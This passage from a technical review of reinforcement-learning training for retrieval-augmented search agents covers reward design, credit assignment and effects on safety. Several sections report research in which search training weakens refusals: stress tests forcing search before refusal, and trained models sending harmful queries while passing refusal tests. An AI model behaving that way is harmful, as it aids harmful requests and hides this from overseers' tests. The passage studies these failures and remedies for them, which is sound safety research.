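The jointly and separately trained versions should also start from the same model, and the separate parts should be properly trained. *JADE* (2026) reports that adding a passage selector to a system of untrained parts lowered its average score from 41.7 to 41.1, but that the selector became useful after joint training. Separate training might have made it useful too. Systems that share a base model can still differ in more than their training structure. In *One Policy Is Enough* (2026), a single policy chose chemistry tools better than a system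 of four models built on the same Qwen base, with an F1 of 95.8 against 90.8. But the policy learned from a reward for its tool choices, while the larger system used a model that scored final answers. The result supports using a single policy, but it is not evidence for training with a final-answer reward.

The way an agent uses its search budget affects results even when the number of searches is equal. *CHART* (2026) compares two agents with the same base model, data, reward and budget of about 25 searches. The agent that sent several searches at once scored 4 percentage points higher than the one that sent them one by one, a difference of only six questions on a test of 150. The surrounding software also matters. In a test reported in *Harness-1*, GPT-5.4 found more of the relevant documents when the program around it did more to organise its results.

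Researchers can swap trained and untrained parts to find out which part improved. *The Fellowship of the Query* (2026) tests all four combinations of original and fine-tuned models for a controller, which runs the searches, and a generator. Exact match rose from 75.3% to 79.5% when both were fine-tuned. Swapping jointly trained parts with separately trained ones would also show how much the jointly trained parts depend on each other.

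### From small models to commercial agents

Lawton, Cao, Zeng, Hussain and their colleagues all trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models may gain less from a better retriever, since a strong agent can often recover from a poor result by searching again. To measure how much poor ranking hurt their agents, Zeng and colleagues moved any retrieved passage with the correct answer to the top of the results. This raised F1 by 26.8% for a 3-billion-parameter agent and by 14.7% for one with 7 billion. BRIDGE's advantage also shrank as model size increased.

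*Think Big, Search Small* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It used a searcher with 1.7 billion parameters, trained separately by imitation, alongside much larger models that broke the questions down. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash broke the questions down, the answers were better with the small searcher than with DeepSeek-V4-Flash doing the searching too. If a small, separately trained part can search this well, joint training has less left to improve.

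Short-answer tests are also poor predictors of how well an agent writes reports. In tests by Hussain and colleagues, Search-R1 scored 9.7 on DeepResearchBench, while a Qwen model of similar size with a search tool and no special training scored 34.4. The two models were built on different generations of Qwen, but Search-R1 had also learned to give short answers because its training rewarded exact matches. A difference of a few points in exact match is therefore weak evidence of which method would produce the better research agent.

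Longer tasks could widen the gap between the methods. Staged training had its largest lead, 4.7 points, on DeepResearchBench. Hussain and colleagues attribute this lead to the benchmark's long runs, which make a single final reward less informative. But the choice of base model can matter about as much. On the same test, GPT-5 with a search tool scored 50.7, and OpenAI's research agent, running on the smaller o4-mini, scored 46.9.

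## What a final-answer reward teaches each stage

A single reward for the final answer can train stages incorrectly even when runs are short, because GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, regardless of its stage.

### Lucky answers and misread passages

Suppose a policy tries the question about the medical journal's publisher five times and answers correctly twice. The mean reward is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.6 / 0.49 = 1.22 and each wrong one −0.4 / 0.49 = −0.82.

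| Attempt | Searches | Answer | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The journal's publisher, then the founding of the Massachusetts Medical Society | 1781, from a passage | 1 | +1.22 |
| 2 | "Oldest medical journals", which finds nothing useful | 1781, from memory | 1 | +1.22 |
| 3 | The same two queries as attempt 1 | 1718, a misreading of the passage | 0 | −0.82 |
| 4 | The founding of the journal | 1812 | 0 | −0.82 |
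| 5 | None | 1820, from memory | 0 | −0.82 |

Training reinforces the useless query in attempt 2 as strongly as the good ones in attempt 1. It also discourages the good queries in attempt 3, where only the reading went wrong. The query about the journal's publisher appears in attempts 1 and 3, so its advantages add up to 0.40, while the useless query's advantage is 1.22, about three times as much.

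These mistakes eventually average out, but that can take many attempts. Suppose 40% of attempts succeed, and a better query would raise this to 45%. After 100 attempts with the better query, the random error in its average reward is about 5 percentage points, as large as the improvement. If the policy can answer from memory without using the search results, better queries bring almost no extra reward.

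Lucky answers are common in real training. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, found that 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions depended on documents missing from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many search agents use. An agent trained with Search-R1's outcome reward still answered 1,697 of them correctly at least once. For 831 of these, every attempt was correct, so GRPO had no difference in reward to learn from. The other 866, about a tenth of the training set, had both right and wrong attempts, so training reinforced the searches in the right attempts even though they could not have found the labelled evidence. Some attempts may have found the answer in another passage, but Zhao and colleagues suspect that many answers came from the model's memory.

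Adding the missing documents and retraining raised average exact match by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the training methods compared. Leaving the affected questions out of training almost eliminated this gain. A developer may therefore gain more from checking that the collection contains the answers to the training questions than from choosing a better training method.

### Rewarding the search before the answer

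*Beyond Outcome Reward* examines how agents search when exact match is their only training reward. The researchers trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on two question sets and tested them on seven. They counted a run as faulty if the agent never searched, repeated a query, or produced an invalid search, such as a malformed tool call or a blank query. The smaller agent had faults in 23.4% of its runs.

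The retrieved text contained the correct answer in 43% of these faulty runs and 64% of the others. Part of this gap exists because a run without a search retrieves nothing. Hard questions may also make an agent both repeat itself and fail to retrieve the answer. Most retrieval failures had another cause, since two thirds of the smaller agent's and four fifths of the larger agent's involved none of these faults.

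The researchers' remedy, DeSA (Decoupling Search and Answering), trains the policy in two phases. In the first, the reward is 1 if any retrieved passage contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise, regardless of what the agent answers. In the second, the reward is exact match between the agent's answer and the correct one. The table shows the smaller agent's results. Recall is the share of questions for which the retrieved text contained the answer.

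| Training | Faulty runs | Recall | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| DeSA after the recall phase | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| DeSA after both phases | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

Almost half of the drop in faulty runs came in the second phase, when only correct answers earned a reward. A final-answer reward can evidently improve searching, at least when the policy already searches fairly well.

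The gain looks smaller when every test set counts equally, with average exact match rising from 0.336 to 0.363 for the smaller agent and from 0.396 to 0.418 for the larger one. About three fifths of the smaller agent's gain came from Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, and that agent's score on Natural Questions fell from 0.397 to 0.375. The larger agent's result is more convincing because it improved on six of the seven tests.

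Giving the smaller agent both rewards at once, with equal weight, produced an average of 0.350, a gain about half as large as DeSA's. The researchers also tried subtracting 0.2 for faulty searches during the recall phase. This cut faulty runs to 5.1% by the end of that phase, but it also slowed the growth in recall, and final exact match was only 0.347.

The recall phase also has to stop at the right time. Exact match peaked after about 50 training steps and then dropped abruptly, while recall kept rising. This is a natural result of a reward that doesn't depend on whether the agent answers correctly, incorrectly or not at all. When the second phase started from a checkpoint after the drop, the agent took much longer to recover its ability to answer, and training was less stable. The researchers therefore recommend switching just before exact match falls, so even the recall phase relies on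 a measure of the final answer.

DeSA applies its rewards at different times during training, but to a single policy with one set of weights. Both DeSA and BRIDGE did better when retrieval improved first, but BRIDGE trained a separate retriever.

### Which part of the agent improved

An agent's exact-match score can rise because it writes better queries, reads passages more carefully, or puts its answer in the right format. *CO-GRAFT* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) measured these contributions by having the original model and a version trained with reinforcement learning write each run together.

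They divided the agent's text into four roles: the reasoning, the decision to search or answer, the query and the final answer. Either version can take each role, which gives 16 combinations. For example, the trained version might write the reasoning and the answer while the original decides when to search and writes the queries. Each version receives everything both have written so far, and the retriever responds to whichever query appears. They ran all the combinations on the same 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and 1,000 from HotpotQA. As a check, they also had one version take all four roles, and the scores were within about a point of those from the ordinary software in 28 of 32 comparisons and within 2.3 points in the rest.

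The value of training one role depends on which other roles have already improved. Suppose a simpler agent has only two roles, writing queries and writing answers, and scores 20 before training. It scores 22 with trained queries, 30 with trained answers and 40 with both. Adding the trained queries first is worth 2 points, and adding them second is worth 10. The *Shapley value* of the queries is the average, 6 points. The value of the answers is the average of 10 and 18, which is 14. The two values add up to the total gain of 20. With four roles, the calculation averages over all 24 orders.

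The next table gives each role's share of the gain on Natural Questions for some of the models trained with GRPO. An "instruct" model has had extra training in following instructions, and a "base" model has not.

| Model | Exact match, before and after | Searches per question, before and after | Reasoning | Decision | Query | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B base | 15.8, 45.2 | 0.9, 1.1 | 70% | 7% | 6% | 17% |
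| Qwen2.5 7B base | 25.5, 48.2 | 1.4, 1.1 | 40% | 9% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5 7B instruct | 30.9, 41.9 | 1.0, 1.2 | 34% | 6% | 14% | 46% |
| Llama 3.2 3B base | 12.6, 44.2 | 0.7, 1.0 | 33% | 18% | 15% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B base | 2.1, 17.2 | 0.2, 0.0 | 27% | 26% | 0% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 1B instruct | 12.7, 28.8 | 0.8, 0.8 | −23% | 41% | 16% | 66% |

Query writing accounted for little of the gain. Chandradevan and colleagues report that its share was at most 15%, although their results show 16% for the smallest instruct model on both test sets.

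The reasoning share could include some skill at searching, because an agent often works out what to look for while reasoning. A further experiment suggests that this effect is small. When the original model received the passages that the trained version had retrieved, exact match rose by at most 3 points. Letting the trained version do the reasoning, with the passages fixed, added 11 to 22 points. Training had mainly improved how the agents used the passages, though the experiment covered only two Qwen models, both trained with PPO.

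The original models' queries may already have been good enough to leave little room for improvement, or the final-answer reward may have failed to improve them. Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence for the second explanation. They took partial search histories from an agent trained only on exact match and asked the untrained model to write the next query. The untrained model's queries retrieved 41.7% of the supporting documents, compared with 37.2% for the trained agent's, although the trained agent retrieved fewer documents that it had already found. DeSA's higher recall also suggests that the searches could have been better.

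The researchers replaced the learned decision to search with a fixed number of searches, from none to four, and left the other roles to the trained version. The best fixed number scored within one point of the learned decision. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this was one search on Natural Questions and two on HotpotQA. The agent seems to have learned how many searches a type of question usually needs, rather than how to judge whether it has enough evidence for a particular question. However, the researchers tested this only on the same two PPO-trained Qwen models and chose the best number using the evaluation questions, which favours the fixed rule.

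Different amounts of searching can also earn nearly the same reward. On Natural Questions, the 7-billion-parameter base model searched 1.1 times per question after GRPO but used all four permitted searches after PPO. It gained 22.7 points with GRPO and 20.8 with PPO. The final-answer reward does little to favor fewer searches because it doesn't penalize extra ones. SmartRAG addresses this by penalizing each search.

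Two Llama models stopped searching during training. The 1-billion-parameter base model had rarely searched before training, and its score still rose from 2.1 to 17.2. The 3-billion-parameter instruct model went from 1.4 searches per question to none, and its score rose only from 29.0 to 32.2. The base model of the same size kept searching and reached 44.2, so the instruct model would probably have gained much more if it had kept searching too. Once a policy has stopped searching, GRPO is unlikely to make it search again, because no attempt in the group includes a search that could earn a higher reward.

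Some of the improvement came only from better formatting. Training raised the share of Natural Questions to which the smallest Qwen base model gave a properly marked answer from 53% to 98%. When Chandradevan and colleagues recalculated each role's share of the improvement with more lenient scoring that gave credit for correct content, the answer role's share fell from 38% to −5% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model. For the smallest Llama instruct model, most of the answer role's contribution remained, so that model had also learned to give better answers.

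The roles can also depend heavily on each other. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama base model, trained reasoning alone raised the Natural Questions score by 0.1 points and the trained decision alone lowered it by 2.5, but together they raised it by 6.4. A developer who tested the two parts separately would wrongly conclude that neither was worth keeping.

The models in these experiments had up to 7 billion parameters, and the questions usually needed one or two searches. Larger models often produce well-formed answers before training with a final-answer reward, so formatting should account for less of their gain. In most of the size comparisons, queries and answers together also accounted for a larger share of the larger model's improvement. It is unknown whether the query share would keep growing in a commercial research agent. A fixed number of searches should work less well for long research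 tasks, because some need far more searching than others.

### Credit for individual searches

If a final-answer reward mostly improves reading and answering, a developer could add a separate reward for each useful search. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with a final-answer reward alone, using the same model, questions and training budget. A different paper with a similar title introduced DeSA.

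They built 14,000 questions from related facts in Wikipedia, which gave them the subquestions behind each question and the passages that answer them. *Coverage* is the share of subquestions for which the agent has retrieved all the labelled passages. Each search gets credit for any coverage it adds, and training compares this credit with what other attempts at the same question earned at the same step. Only the words of the query receive the extra credit:

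advantage of a query token = advantage of the attempt + 0.5 · (L / n) · z

Here L is the length of the whole tool call, n is the length of the query, and z is the credit, rescaled within the group as GRPO rescales rewards.

In the publisher example, the two subquestions are who publishes the journal and when that organisation began. The first search adds half the coverage in attempts 1 and 3 and nothing in attempts 2 and 4. Attempt 5 has no search to compare. The mean credit is 0.25 and so is the standard deviation, which makes z either +1 or −1. If the tool call is twice as long as the query, the extra term is also +1 or −1. (Huang and colleagues use a slightly different standard deviation, which would make these numbers a little smaller.)

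| Attempt | First query | Outcome reward only | With search credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | +1.22 | +2.22 |
| 2 | Useless, lucky answer | +1.22 | +0.22 |
| 3 | Good, misread passage | −0.82 | +0.18 |
| 4 | Wrong target | −0.82 | −1.82 |

Training now encourages the good query in attempt 3 and barely reinforces the useless one in attempt 2. But the second query in attempt 3 still has a negative advantage. Only attempts 1 and 3 made a second search, and both found the date, so they did equally well at that step.

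With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, search credit raised average F1 over seven test sets from 51.3 to 54.3 and exact match from 39.2 to 42.6. F1 rose by 4.8 points on questions that require several facts and by 1.2 on simpler ones. Adding the same credit to the reward for the whole attempt instead raised F1 only to 52.6. Shuffling the credit among searches from different attempts at the same question lowered F1 from 54.3 to 52.2, so about two thirds of the gain depended on crediting the right search.

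The benefit came mostly from questions on which the attempts' answer scores differed. When Huang and colleagues gave search credit only for these questions, F1 was 54.0, compared with 52.1 when they gave it only for questions on which every attempt had the same answer score. Correcting misplaced credit therefore helped more than supplying a signal where GRPO had none.

On 1,200 separate questions, search credit raised average coverage from 27.5% to 32.0%, with almost no increase in the number of searches. At the same coverage, the two agents' answers were about equally good. Search credit helped the agent find evidence but probably did not help it use that evidence better. This complements the results of Chandradevan and colleagues, in which the final-answer reward mostly improved the use of evidence.

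Huang and colleagues tested only one model and one retriever, and they used the seven test sets while developing the method, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new tests. Their method also needs a labelled passage for every subquestion. A version without these labels, which gave credit when a retrieved document contained the final answer, still reached an F1 of 53.5. Shuffling the credit lowered this to 50.4, slightly below training on the outcome alone.

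Some ways of rewarding steps work less well. Zhao and colleagues compared an outcome reward with three step-level methods in five combinations of model and tool-call format. The outcome reward had the highest average exact match in three of the five. None of the step-level methods checked whether the retrieved text contained the needed evidence. One rewarded searches that raised the model's own probability of the correct answer. It nearly matched the outcome reward with Qwen3 8B, but with an older Qwen base model it scored 29.7, compared with 45.5 for the outcome reward. Zhao and colleagues think the base model's probabilities were too unreliable to guide training.

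*LOTAPO* (2026) describes a related method that deletes one search and its results from a finished run and measures how the policy's probability of the correct answer changes. Deleting the useless search in attempt 2 should barely change that probability, so the search would earn almost no credit. The method needs no labelled passages, but it too depends on the quality of the model's probabilities.

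Like VRAG, another method in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues improved retrieval but not answers. It raised the share of supporting documents each query found from 40.0% to 49.6%. But its agent searched less often than the one trained on the outcome alone, and its average exact match was lower (47.2 versus 49.5).

Step credit has also helped on longer tasks. In *EG-GRPO*, Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to search the live web and credited the step that first found each fact needed for the answer. A language model judged which pages supported which facts. Before designing the method, they had found that failed runs, which earn nothing under an outcome reward, still typically collected 26% of the needed facts, compared with 42% for successful runs.

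Across five difficult tests, the method scored an average of 5.0 points higher than GRPO with an outcome reward for a 4-billion-parameter model and 3.6 points higher for a 30-billion-parameter model. On BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, the larger model's score rose only from 10.3% to 11.1%. With the outcome reward alone, the smaller model made far fewer tool calls as training went on, while step credit kept it searching longer. Luo and colleagues also tested the method from *STAMP* (2026), which similarly credits the action that first exposes verified evidence. Its average gains over GRPO were only 0.9 and 2.1 points, so the details of how training compares steps seem to matter.

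The weight of the step credit also matters. On GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 34.7% without step credit, 45.9% with a weight of 0.5, and 37.2% with a weight of 1. Too much credit for collecting evidence can weaken the training for the answer itself, as it did when DeSA's recall phase ran too long.

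## Whether the stages pursue the same objective

Rewarding an intermediate step gives the system a second target, and training can improve the system on one target while making it worse on the other. *Objective consistency* is the degree to which the stages' training targets agree with each other and with what the designers want. When the stages are trained separately, each has its own target, and these targets may conflict. End-to-end training gives every trained stage the same target, but any mismatch between that target and what the designers want affects all of them.

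### Good parts that make a bad system

Suppose a company builds a search assistant for its own documents and wants it to decline when the documents don't contain the answer. It trains the query stage for recall, measured as the share of answerable questions for which the retrieved text contains the answer. The retriever always returns the five highest-scoring passages. The company trains the generator to decline when evidence is missing, using examples in which it has replaced the right passages with random ones.

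Each part passes its own test. The query stage reaches a recall of 95%, the retriever always returns the five closest passages, and the generator declines to answer in 95% of the test cases with random passages. The company then tries the whole system on 1,000 questions, 800 of which have an answer in the documents. The retriever finds 760 of those answers and misses 40, so the system should decline those 40 questions and the 200 that have no answer. The passages retrieved for these 240 questions are about the right product or department but lack the answer. The generator never saw such passages in training, and its own test used random ones. If it declines only 5% of the 240, it declines 12 and guesses at 228.

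The query stage's score doesn't depend on what it retrieves for unanswerable questions, and the retriever always returns something. If someone notices this mismatch between the stages, the company could train the generator on passages from its own retriever that look relevant but don't contain the answer.

Real generators are less extreme but have the same weakness. *Sufficient Context* (2024) sorts questions by whether the retrieved text is enough to answer them. When it wasn't, models declined more often but also gave more wrong answers, and every model tested guessed in many cases where it should have declined. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) describes a set-up close to the invented one, in which small models with fixed weights always receive five passages and are told to answer or abstain. In one condition, the researchers replaced the correct answer in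 a passage with a plausible wrong one and added four high-ranking passages that lacked the answer. The models should have abstained, but instructions alone didn't make them do so reliably.

End-to-end training could remove the mismatch between the parts, but an exact-match reward would still encourage guessing. If the policy has a chance p of being right, a guess earns p on average and declining earns nothing, so guessing is never worse. To make declining worthwhile, the designers have to subtract some amount c for a wrong answer. Answering then earns

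p − c(1 − p), which is positive only when p > c / (1 + c)

With c = 1, the policy should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 4, when it is more than 80% likely to be right. Exact match sets c to zero, so a wrong answer is no worse than no answer, and few companies would choose that setting for a medical or legal assistant.

### Relevant passages and useful passages

A retriever usually learns to find passages that people would call relevant to the question, but the generator needs passages that help it answer. In *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) scored the retriever's results using several kinds of label, then checked whether higher scores went with better answers from the generator.

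Their own method, eRAG, gives the generator one passage at a time and labels the passage by the quality of the resulting answer. The labels are then combined into a score for the whole list of passages. The table shows how this score correlates with answer quality when a keyword search supplied the passages, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Each range covers several ways of combining the labels.

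| Source of the labels | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Articles marked as evidence in the dataset | 0.16 to 0.22 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| Whether the passage contains the answer | 0.33 to 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| Another language model's judgement | 0.01 to 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.03 |
| The generator's own success (eRAG) | 0.49 to 0.53 | 0.59 to 0.63 |

The correlations for the dataset's labels are surprisingly low, partly because the researchers counted every passage in a marked article as relevant, even those unrelated to the question. The generator also had only 60 million parameters, and a modern model might make better use of relevant passages. eRAG has an advantage too, because its labels come from the same generator whose success they predict. Still, even labels based on checking for the correct answer predicted the generator's success less well than labels based on its own performance.

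More recent work defines usefulness for a particular model. In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the utility of passage d for model L on question q is

u(d; L, q) = accuracy of L with d − accuracy of L without any passage

For a single question, the utility is 1, 0 or −1. The page that dates the Massachusetts Medical Society to 1781 has utility 1 for a model that would otherwise get the year wrong, and 0 for a model that already knows it. A page about the journal has utility −1 if it leads a model that knew the year to answer 1812. The reward in s3 uses a similar subtraction, but with simple retrieval as the baseline.

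Training a retriever on these labels should bring its target closer to the generator's. However, the labels may no longer fit if the generator changes. They also give no credit to a passage that supports an answer the generator could already produce without it, although a user who wants to check the answer may need that passage. The retriever and the generator can therefore have the same target and still not do what the designers want.

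### Local rewards that follow the final result

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, give each part of a system its own target, a learned score for its output called a *local reward*, but try to make all the targets agree with the final result. A local reward should rank one output above another only if the higher-ranked output leads to an equal or better final result on average, given the parts that come after it.

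To learn the local reward for a query writer, Optimas runs the system up to that part and samples two queries for the same question. For the medical journal question, one query might ask who publishes the journal and the other when the journal began. Optimas then runs the rest of the system several times with each query. If the first query leads to an average final score of 0.6 and the second to 0.1, the first becomes the preferred output. A language model learns the local reward r from many such pairs by minimising

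−log σ(r(preferred) − r(other)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If the preferred query scores 2 higher than the other, this loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13.

Optimas then improves one part at a time against its local reward. It can change a model's weights with reinforcement learning, rewrite a prompt, or try different settings such as the number of passages. It keeps a change only if the final score rises on a small validation set. It then updates the local rewards with new pairs, because a query that suited the old generator may not suit the new one.

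Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems, each with its own measure of success:

| Task | Before tuning | Best other tuning method | Optimas | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 21.9 | 24.2 | 99 |
| Medical questions | 57.5 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 500 |
| Biomedical database search | 40.7 | 41.4 | 50.5 | 96 |
| HotpotQA | 33.8 | 44.9 | 50.5 | 100 |
| Writing code | 36.7 | 35.7 | 38.9 | 70 |

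The paper reports an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best baseline, but for product recommendation and code, the calculation doesn't use the strongest alternative in its results. Using the strongest alternative in every case gives about 10.6%. Most of the test sets are also small. In product recommendation, the tuned system made three more correct predictions out of 99 than the untuned system.

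Optimas trained weights only in the product recommendation system. For HotpotQA, it tuned the number of retrieved passages and the prompts of GPT-4o-mini, a model used through an API. The closest competitor there was DSPy, which the researchers limited to changing instructions, without its usual worked examples. Tuning the number of passages may therefore explain part of Optimas's lead. The results are good evidence for using local rewards to tune systems built on API models, but weaker evidence for using them to train weights.

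The local rewards agreed with the final result in 78% of pairs on average, a large improvement over GPT-4o, which did no better than chance when given 20 examples and asked to judge the same outputs. Agreement was 72% for HotpotQA, so the rewards still ranked the worse output higher in more than a quarter of those pairs. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method reaches a point where changing any one part alone would not help. The system could still get stuck there if, for example, a new style of query helps only when the generator's prompt also changes.

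Optimas also shows how a shared target can pass on an unwanted preference. The local reward for the HotpotQA answer generator learned to favour short answers, and the tuned prompt explicitly limited their length. This suited the overall target, F1, which penalises extra words, but a user who wanted an explanation would be worse off. However, the preference was visible in the prompt, where a developer could find and remove it.

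### How search training affects refusals

A reward for correct answers also leaves out safety. Developers train assistants to refuse harmful requests, usually before training them to search. The questions in search training are typically harmless, so the reward doesn't measure whether the model still refuses harmful ones.

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training, using harmful requests from public test sets. Another language model judged whether each response was unsafe. The agents could search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to three times. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses from two Qwen models on two of the test sets, the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB) and StrongREJECT. The last two rows are for agents trained with the paper's remedy.

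| System | 3B, RRB | 3B, StrongREJECT | 7B, RRB | 7B, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without search | 29.8 | 31.3 | 16.2 | 14.3 |
| Same model with search | 39.8 | 52.7 | 29.1 | 27.3 |
| Trained on correct answers with PPO | 51.4 | 63.5 | 32.4 | 36.3 |
| Trained on correct answers with GRPO | | | 23.0 | 20.0 |
| SafeSearch with PPO | 14.3 | 15.0 | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| SafeSearch with GRPO | | | 1.0 | 0.5 |

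For the larger model, most of the increase in unsafe responses on RRB came from adding search, before any search training. Training with PPO then made its responses somewhat less safe, while GRPO made them safer than they were before training. Zhan and colleagues penalized departures from the original model more strongly with GRPO, which may have preserved its refusals. The smaller model became much less safe after PPO. Size may matter in other ways, since adding search to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model barely changed its rate of unsafe responses.

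A simple pipeline with no trained search policy was no safer. In this pipeline, the 7-billion-parameter model always searched for the user's exact request, whereas an agent can decide not to search. The model then answered from the results and gave unsafe responses to 44.3% of the RRB requests.

Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, found that training a model to search can make it less safe in ways that ordinary tests can miss. They trained Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions by searching, rewarding correct answers and the right format. In ordinary use, the trained models refused harmful requests about as well as the originals, often by turning the request into a harmless search about its legal consequences. In a stress test, the models were made to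 start searching before they could refuse. The safety of their queries, as rated by another language model, fell by up to 68.6% for Qwen and 69.6% for Llama. The original models also did worse under this test, but by less.

Even without the stress test, the trained Llama model sent harmful queries in 57.1% of cases when it searched the web, although its refusal score was above 96 out of 100. Sharing a reward therefore doesn't guarantee that two stages of one policy behave consistently on requests the reward never covered. A test that scored only refusals would have missed these queries.

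Yang and colleagues attribute the effect to a conflict between two training stages. Queries that closely follow the user's request tend to find the right answer, so the reward reinforces them. But the earlier safety training had taught the model to redirect harmful requests. In their stress test, GRPO did more damage than PPO, whereas Zhan and colleagues found the opposite. The two papers measure different things and use different training settings, so they don't show that either algorithm is generally safer.

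The effect can also occur without final-answer rewards. *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on apparently harmless agent tasks weakened refusals across several models and domains. A developer who trains the stages separately on good examples therefore still has to check whether the generator refuses as it did before.

### Rewarding safe queries as well as safe answers

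The remedy from Zhan and colleagues mixes ordinary questions with potentially harmful requests during training. Ordinary questions still earn a reward for exact match. For the harmful requests, the PPO version uses

reward = 0.5 × (answer score + 0.01 × query scores)

plus a small penalty for bad formatting. An unsafe answer scores −1.5, and a safe one scores from 1 to 4 depending on how helpful it is, so the policy earns more for safe advice than for a bare refusal. Each safe query adds 1 to the query scores and each unsafe query subtracts 3.5, with later queries counting slightly less.

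A policy that makes one search and then gives a safe answer with a helpfulness of 3 earns 1.505 if the query was safe and 1.4825 if it was not. The difference is small, but training applies the query score at the end of the query itself, which helps with credit assignment.

Removing the query score raised the share of unsafe responses on RRB from 2.2% to 8.9% for the larger model and made safe answers less helpful. But a simpler reward that only distinguished safe from unsafe answers produced 3.0% unsafe responses without a query score. It mainly taught the agent to refuse outright and stop searching, and the agent's safe answers averaged 1.84 for helpfulness, compared with 2.69 for the full method. Most of the safety gain therefore came from adding safety to the final target, and rewarding queries and helpfulness made the safe agent more useful.

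The full method largely preserved ordinary performance. Compared with training on correct answers alone, the larger agent's exact match was the same on TriviaQA (54.9) and slightly higher on HotpotQA. Filters improved safety much less than the full method did. Blocking unsafe queries lowered the share of unsafe responses on RRB only from 32.4% to 30.5%, and removing unsafe documents lowered it only to 31.7%, because the model could still produce a harmful answer from its own knowledge.

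These results have two main weaknesses. The same language model supplied the safety rewards and judged the test responses, so the agent may have learned to give some unsafe responses that this model rates as safe. The Wikipedia collection contains less dangerous material than the open web.

Yang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no harmful requests in the training data. Before training, they find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful queries from harmless ones. During training, they subtract a penalty from the reward when the activations at the start of a query point towards the harmful side:

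reward = task reward − λ · max(0, **h** · **d**)

Here **h** is the activations and **d** the harmful direction, both scaled to length 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty restored the safety of the queries to about the original level in the two models tested, with little effect on answer accuracy and 0.3% more computation. A penalty based on a random direction had no effect. However, the researchers checked the penalty with the same stress test that had revealed the problem, and they leave open whether it would withstand attacks designed to get around it.

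Checking only queries and answers may miss problems in between, such as unsafe reasoning about a retrieved page. In *COMPASS*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the first risky step in an unsafe run and have the original model write a safer alternative. Training then raises the probability of the safer step relative to the risky one, and does the same for later steps and the final answer. They used 2,000 safety examples and 8,000 ordinary questions, compared with about 12,000 and 79,000 for SafeSearch, and report a good balance between safety and answer quality.

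### When relevant pages make answers less safe

Relevance can also conflict with safety. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight models harmful requests along with real web pages on the same subject. Even pages that argued against the harmful act or warned of its dangers raised the models' harmfulness scores by an average of 25% compared with no retrieval. The effect was strongest when the page was relevant, so a retriever that is good at finding relevant pages can make the generator less likely to refuse.

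Separating fetching from answering at run time made the models slightly safer. The average score, on a scale from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance), was 2.66 when the model fetched a page and answered in response to one request, and 2.44 when it fetched the page in an earlier step. One of the eight models showed no benefit. The experiment changed only how the models ran, so it doesn't show whether training the stages separately would have made them safer.

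## Whether the intermediate steps show how the answer was reached

Developers who check an agent's queries, reasoning or citations rely on them to show how the agent reached its answer. A step is *visible* if someone can inspect it, *readable* if a person can understand it, and *faithful* if it reflects what caused the answer. A step can be visible but not readable, or readable but not faithful.

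Some intermediate steps aren't visible. *A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) collected queries from open search agents but left out commercial ones because they don't expose their intermediate data. Other steps are visible but unreadable. An engineer can print the vector that a query encoder produces, but can't tell from its several hundred numbers what was being searched for. A readable step can also be unfaithful. Suppose a model learned in training that the Massachusetts Medical Society dates from 1781, then retrieves a page with the same date and cites it. The citation supports the answer, but the model would have written 1781 without the page.

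A step can also be accurate but show only part of how the system reached its answer. The retriever receives the exact words of the query, so a logged query shows what the system searched for, but not why the model chose those words or whether the results affected the answer.

### What rewards do to the wording of queries

A query writer trained on human examples usually writes queries that people can understand. A reward for the final answer does not encourage this, because it depends only on how the query affects the answer.

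An early system from Google shows how far the wording of rewritten questions can drift. *Ask the Right Questions* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2017) trained a rewriter to turn each question into several new versions. BiDAF, an existing question-answering model, answered every version, and another model picked the best answer. The rewriter's reward was the F1 score of BiDAF's answers. The original questions came from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with capital letters and common words removed.

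In *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (2018), the same team compared the rewriter's language before and after reinforcement learning, using about 12,000 questions. Given a clue about the count who wrote *War and Peace* and influenced Gandhi, the rewriter produced "Who influenced count wrote war?" before reinforcement learning, when it had learned only to paraphrase. Afterwards it produced "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?"

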